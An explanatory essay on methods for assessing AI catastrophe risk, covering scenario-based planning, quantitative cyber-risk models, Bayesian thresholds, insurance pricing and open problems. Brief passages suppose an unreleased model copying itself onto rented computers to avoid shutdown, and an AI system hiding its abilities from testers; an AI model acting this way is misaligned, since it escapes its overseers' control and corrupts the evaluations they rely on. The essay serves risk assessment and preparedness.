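Britain's 2026 National Risk Register has no reasonable worst case for AI because the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that can make acute emergencies such as cyberattacks more likely or more severe.

Covering AI-enabled attacks under existing scenarios avoids counting the same emergency twice. If a cyberattack closes a hospital, doctors have to move the same patients whether or not the attackers used AI. Officials can also raise their estimate of the cyber scenario's likelihood as AI improves.

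A cyberattack scenario works less well as a stand-in for an emergency that would not exist without AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Someone would have to notice, decide which agency was in charge, and find a legal power to make the computers' owner shut the model down. A cyberattack scenario might not raise any of these questions. Officials made a similar mistake before Covid-19, when they let influenza stand for all pandemics.

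Mengesha and colleagues also blame the national assessment's two-year horizon and its entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. But the government has already lengthened the horizon for accidents and natural hazards, and the threshold should not be much of an obstacle because, as they note, some AI forecasts are far above it. The decision to classify AI as a chronic risk is the more important barrier, and the government could reverse it for a few acute scenarios without changing its method.

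### Choosing scenarios for variety

Mengesha and colleagues instead propose starting from what a government would need to be able to do. They want scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible, rather than the most likely ones. As a warning, they cite the 15 scenarios that the US government used for national planning in the 2000s. Twelve of these involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

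The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each class they picked three yes-or-no questions. The questions for cyberattacks were whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers, and if several fitted, they took the most severe. This would give 32 scenarios across the four classes, but the final set has 28, of which seven are existential.

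They also listed 65 things that a government might need to do, such as containing an AI system already in use or acting jointly with other countries. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers five questions:

- Does the scenario call for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
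- How much harm would it do to others?

A government can then apply any decision rule it prefers. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing serious harm. Under a stricter rule, it counts only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis. It can also consider only the existential scenarios as insurance against the worst case, an approach similar to maximin.

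So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the results as illustrative. In nearly all cases, a government would need to prepare in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32% (about nine). In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were each necessary for the government's response to succeed.

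If these results hold up with more raters, a government could begin with coordination before deciding how likely any AI catastrophe is. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and building contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, which would cost little. Britain could include this work in its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which examined 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026.

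Selecting scenarios for variety still involves judgements about likelihood. The researchers took their four classes from published work on the most worrying threats, and people worry partly about what they think could happen. Counting every scenario equally also means that a far-fetched combination of answers influences the result as much as an event that has nearly happened. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the mix of scenarios becomes a hidden weighting, but they prefer this to estimating probabilities that nobody knows.

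The method at least makes the weighting easy to examine. Someone who thinks the seven existential scenarios are too speculative can remove them and count again. If coordination still ranks first, the government can name a lead agency without settling whether those scenarios are too speculative. If containing AI systems drops in the ranking, the case for spending heavily on it depends on those seven scenarios, and officials would need to judge how credible they are.

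## Putting numbers on AI catastrophe scenarios

Officials who want to judge how credible an AI catastrophe is will eventually ask for its probability and its cost. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to estimate both. The most detailed results so far are about cyberattacks, because attackers already use AI and there are at least some records of what attacks cost.

### An invented country under cyberattack

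Suppose an analyst lists three cyberattacks that AI could help someone carry out against a country, and assumes that at most one of them happens in a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware spreads through small companies | 30% | $100m | $30m |
| An attack halts a large payments company | 2% | $5,000m | $100m |
| An attack disables the power grid for weeks | 0.05% | $500,000m | $250m |
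| Total | | | $380m |

The grid attack accounts for about two thirds of the expected loss, although it is 600 times less likely than the ransomware. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the number the analyst knows least about.

| Assumption about the grid attack | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | $380m |
| Left out as not credible | $130m |
| Ten times more likely (0.5%) | $2,630m |
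| Ten times less likely (0.005%) | $155m |

An analyst who discards any scenario rarer than one in 1,000 a year would report $130 million, about a third of the full figure. A probability of 0.005% would give a similar result, so leaving the scenario out is much like claiming to know that its probability is tiny. An error of a factor of ten in either direction gives a range of $155 million to $2.63 billion. The same error about the payments company would give a range of $290 million to $1.28 billion.

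### From attackers to yearly losses

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure for estimating the yearly harm from one type of attack, with and without AI.

They first choose scenarios by combining attackers, targets and attack methods. For attackers, they use a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from amateurs to the most capable states. With standard lists of targets and attack methods, this gives 560 combinations. They discard unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defence systems, and favour attacks that have been common in the past, while adding a few new elements.

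The second step is to turn each scenario into a calculation:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. The researchers take these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving through it. They leave out a tactic if failing at it would not ruin the attack.

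Next they estimate a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident reports and police and industry statistics. An outside expert reviews each baseline. To test whether these reviews work, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

The fourth and fifth steps connect AI test scores to the calculation. The team picks a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI systems, and ranks its tasks by difficulty. For a given task, experts then estimate how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a particular stage with an AI system that can reliably solve that task but none harder. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss and revise their answers.

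In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) gives a distribution of yearly harm instead of a single number.

Because these factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in harm. Suppose 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $100 million. If AI brings in ten more gangs and raises the attempts per gang to 30, the success rate to 15%, and the damage per success to $1.2 million, no factor grows by more than half, but the yearly harm more than triples to $324 million. A test that measured only how well AI writes malicious code could miss most of this increase.

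### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs increased most, because AI can already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. A hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates well above the October 2025 level. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four factors in the calculation was the main cause of the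 increase across scenarios.

The human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them. For the other scenarios, the team relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

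For the ransomware scenario, where the two can be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. The human distribution also had a heavier tail, with a mean above the middle half of the results. The team accepts that its totals for the other scenarios may be too low.

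Two scenarios showed a fall in expected loss at the October 2025 level: state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the fall may also come from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the team calculates the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

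mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline is between 1 and 27 attacks a year, most likely 2, with a mean of 6. The estimate with AI is between 1 and 5, most likely 3, with a mean of 3. The most likely number of attacks has risen by half, but the mean has halved, only because the second range has no long upper tail. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which could explain at least part of the fall.

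The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify those they dispute. The results are also a year old, and AI systems improve quickly. A benchmark stops being useful for this method once AI systems can solve all of it, because a better system would get the same score.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

A regulator may care less about the average loss than about whether the risk of a very bad event is above some limit. Jackson, Raman, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Murray and colleagues use such networks to add up the harm from particular attacks, whereas Jackson and colleagues would use them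 to estimate the chance of crossing a threshold that would trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

In an invented example of such a network, the threshold is a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion, the figure in California's law. The yearly probability of such an attack depends on whether an AI system can find serious flaws in industrial software and on how good the country's defences are.

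| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI system cannot find the flaws | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| AI system can find the flaws | 1% | 5% |

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system can find the flaws and a 40% chance that defences are weak. Weighting the four cells accordingly gives a 0.73% chance of crossing the threshold in a year. The system then passes a test that capable systems pass 90% of the time and incapable ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises to:

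(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

The chance of crossing the threshold rises to 1.9%. If the government's limit were 1%, the test result would require action. Better defences could be enough, without any change to the AI system, because cutting the chance that they are weak from 40% to 5% would lower the figure to 0.87%.

A network like this is easy to update and shows the role of defences. It becomes hard to fill in as it grows, because an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* is more a proposal than a finished model, and it recommends starting with small or medium-sized networks built for narrow questions.

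Like value at risk, a threshold doesn't show how large the losses beyond it could be. In the three-cyberattack example, the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is 2.05%, nearly all of it from the attack on the payments company. Making the grid attack ten times more likely raises this chance only to 2.5%, but it raises the expected loss sevenfold. A government that cared about the grid would need a second threshold, perhaps at $100 billion, and the chance of crossing it is just as uncertain as the chance of the grid attack.

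### Orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers can often use the failure rates of a power station's parts to calculate how likely the station is to fail. Developers cannot divide an AI system into parts this way, and its behaviour may change when someone retrains it or gives it new tools. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system's risks to analysing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

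They therefore organise the search for hazards around the AI system's characteristics. Assessors go through its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the system were bad at something or very good at it. They work forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible.

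The assessors then place each scenario in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, which runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands typically span an order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues quote a formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities for the grid attack were 50%, 10% and 1%, their product would be 0.05%, the figure in the invented example. The formula is written for misuse, so it would need different steps for an accident or a system that escapes its developer's control.

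When nobody has seen the event, bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but they leave a wide range. An annual probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, combined with a loss between $100 billion and $1 trillion, gives an expected loss between $10 million and $1 billion a year. That is enough to show that the grid attack could matter more than the ransomware, but a regulator with a limit of $300 million a year could not tell whether the country exceeded it.

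All the results go into a "report card" with the assumptions written beside them. This may be the framework's most useful feature, because a reader who doubts an assumption can see which estimates depend on it.

### Storytellers and underwriters

These methods can estimate only scenarios that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes an institution that would keep moving events out of the last group. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the two teams would repeat the process.

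The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in central Atlanta, including damaged property, lost business and injured workers. The request specified the street corner, time of day, wind speed and amount of radioactive caesium in the car.

Keeping the two teams apart protects the estimates from the writers' enthusiasm, because someone who has spent a month inventing a story may find it too convincing. An underwriter who has only read the story can ask which steps are hard and who might stop it, so Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to include many causes and countermeasures. They argue that this process would produce better estimates than looking only at past events, and that it could also calm people, because a frightening idea may look unlikely once someone has to write out every step.

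The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of this, though, because the government asked what the bomb would cost but not how likely it was. Underwriters have little experience with events that have never happened, and separating them from the writers doesn't change that. The same event could also be counted several times. If the writers produced ten versions of the grid attack and the underwriters gave each a 0.05% chance, the total would come to 0.5%, even if the ten stories were one attack with different details.

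Carpenter and colleagues begin with a simple insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes occur at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution. If *n* catastrophes have happened by time *t*, the total loss is:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *Z*₁ is the loss from the first event, *Z*₂ from the second, and so on. When the size of a loss does not depend on how often events occur, the expected total is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss. Treating the probabilities of the three cyberattacks as yearly rates gives 0.3205 attacks a year with an average loss of about $1.19 billion, so the expected total is again $380 million.

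The estimated chance of a very large loss depends heavily on the distribution chosen for the losses. The simplest version of the model uses an exponential distribution, in which very large losses are extremely rare. With an average loss of $1.19 billion, the chance that an attack would cost more than $500 billion would be about one in 10¹⁸³. In the invented list, which has the same average, it is about one in 640. An underwriter who fitted an exponential distribution to that average would therefore get the expected loss right but conclude that the grid attack was virtually impossible. Carpenter and colleagues start with the simple model and then move to a broader family of random processes, called Lévy processes.

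### What an insurer would pay for

Insurers nearly always limit what they will pay, so if AI losses have a heavy tail, premiums may leave out most of the expected loss. Premiums are still an attractive way to price AI risk up to that limit, because insurers lose their own money if they are wrong.

Suppose an insurer covers the three cyberattacks but pays at most $1 billion for any one of them. Its expected payments are:

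(30% × $100m) + (2% × $1,000m) + (0.05% × $1,000m) = $50.5m

The other $329.5 million of expected loss, or 87%, falls on victims or taxpayers. The grid attack accounts for two thirds of the country's expected loss but only 1% of the insurer's. If the attack became ten times more likely, a fair premium would rise by 9%, to $55 million, while the country's expected loss would rise to $2.63 billion. An AI company paying this premium could lower it substantially by preventing ransomware, but hardly at all by making the grid attack less likely.

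Removing the limit would not solve the problem. Under the 1-in-200-year standard, an insurer covering all losses would need only $5 billion in capital, the cost of the payments attack. Even the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, $54.5 billion, is only about a tenth of the cost of the grid attack.

Insurance prices may therefore be a fair guide to common AI accidents but give almost no information about catastrophes. Governments would probably have to bear the largest losses, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that governments would then need their own estimates.

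### Which scenarios should count

Researchers disagree about how to choose the scenarios. Murray and colleagues prefer a small representative set. They admit that theirs favours attacks that were common in the past, but argue that truly new attacks will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may well be true of the number of attacks, but in the invented example the grid attack makes up less than 0.2% of expected attacks and two thirds of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues also say in the same paper that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and that analysts should model the tail separately.

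Each scenario in a representative set also stands for others like it. If one ransomware scenario stands for ten similar ones, analysts have to multiply its loss by ten before comparing it with a national limit, and that multiplier is another guess.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the habit of assessing whichever hazards people mention most. Going through a system's characteristics one by one should reveal dangers that have no precedent, but it produces a number of scenarios that Murray and colleagues call "potentially overwhelming". Murray's expert panels can need up to a month of part-time work for one model. At that pace, a single panel would take almost 47 years to model all 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. Estimating in broad bands or using language models would be faster but less accurate.

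Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine guarantees and probabilities, as they found other industries do. A guarantee here means evidence that an unacceptable event cannot happen under stated conditions. Developers would estimate probabilities for everything else, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. Guarantees are most useful for scenarios like the grid attack, because they do not require knowing whether the probability is 0.5% or 0.005%.

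However, nobody can yet give such a guarantee for the internal workings of an advanced AI system. Developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to prove what a system will never do. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI whose safety can be proved. In the meantime, some guarantees can come from outside the system. If a power station's switches have no connection to any network, an AI agent cannot operate them remotely, however capable it is, though it could still help someone who works there to do so. This approach also needs a thorough search for hazards, because unacceptable events must be listed before anyone can rule them out.

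The best choice depends on the decision. A company deciding which defences to buy first can learn a lot from nine well-studied attacks, because it needs to know which defence helps most, not the total risk. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release also has to consider the risks those nine leave out.

### Doubts from inside the field

In September 2026, several of the people who developed these methods published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a list of the field's problems that drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto are among the co-authors. The group has an interest in seeing more research on the subject, but many of the criticisms apply to its own work, which makes them more credible.

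Most current models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. Suppose instead that the AI system is equally likely to be skilled, with a 90% chance of success at every stage, or unskilled, with a 10% chance. Each stage still has a 50% chance on average, but the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time, more than five times as often.

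Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before and the AI system's test score. They do not model other links, such as easier attacks attracting more attackers. Modeling every link would take a lot of work, because five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. A shared error in the tests would be worse. If testers failed to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system hid them, the risk estimates for every scenario would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they included it.

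The baselines are unreliable too. Criminals do not publish their failures, many victims keep quiet, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether an attacker used AI. Attackers who work without AI will also become harder to find, so researchers will have no clean baseline for comparison. They may have to create one by recruiting volunteers and giving only some of them access to an AI system.

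Participants also worried that the models are static while attackers and defenders keep adapting. They thought many estimates are lower bounds because each model covers only part of the possible harm. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a system is safe.

Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes have not happened. If the yearly chance of a grid attack were 0.05%, the probability of thirty years without one would be 98.5%. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, that probability would still be 86%. Thirty years without an attack would therefore hardly help an analyst choose between an expected loss of $380 million and one of $2.63 billion.

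Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying each input to see whether the conclusions change, or building several models with different structures to see whether they lead to the same choice of defences. Agreement is reassuring only if the models do not share the same mistakes, and two models based on the same benchmark or language model might well share them. Using language models as estimators is a further worry, according to the workshop paper, because they are the same kind of system whose risks they are estimating.

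Predictions about ordinary attacks offer a better test. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which it locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large in their data. If they saw no such increase, the researchers would have to revise the model. Finding it would give the researchers more reason to trust their ransomware estimates but teach them very little about the power grid.
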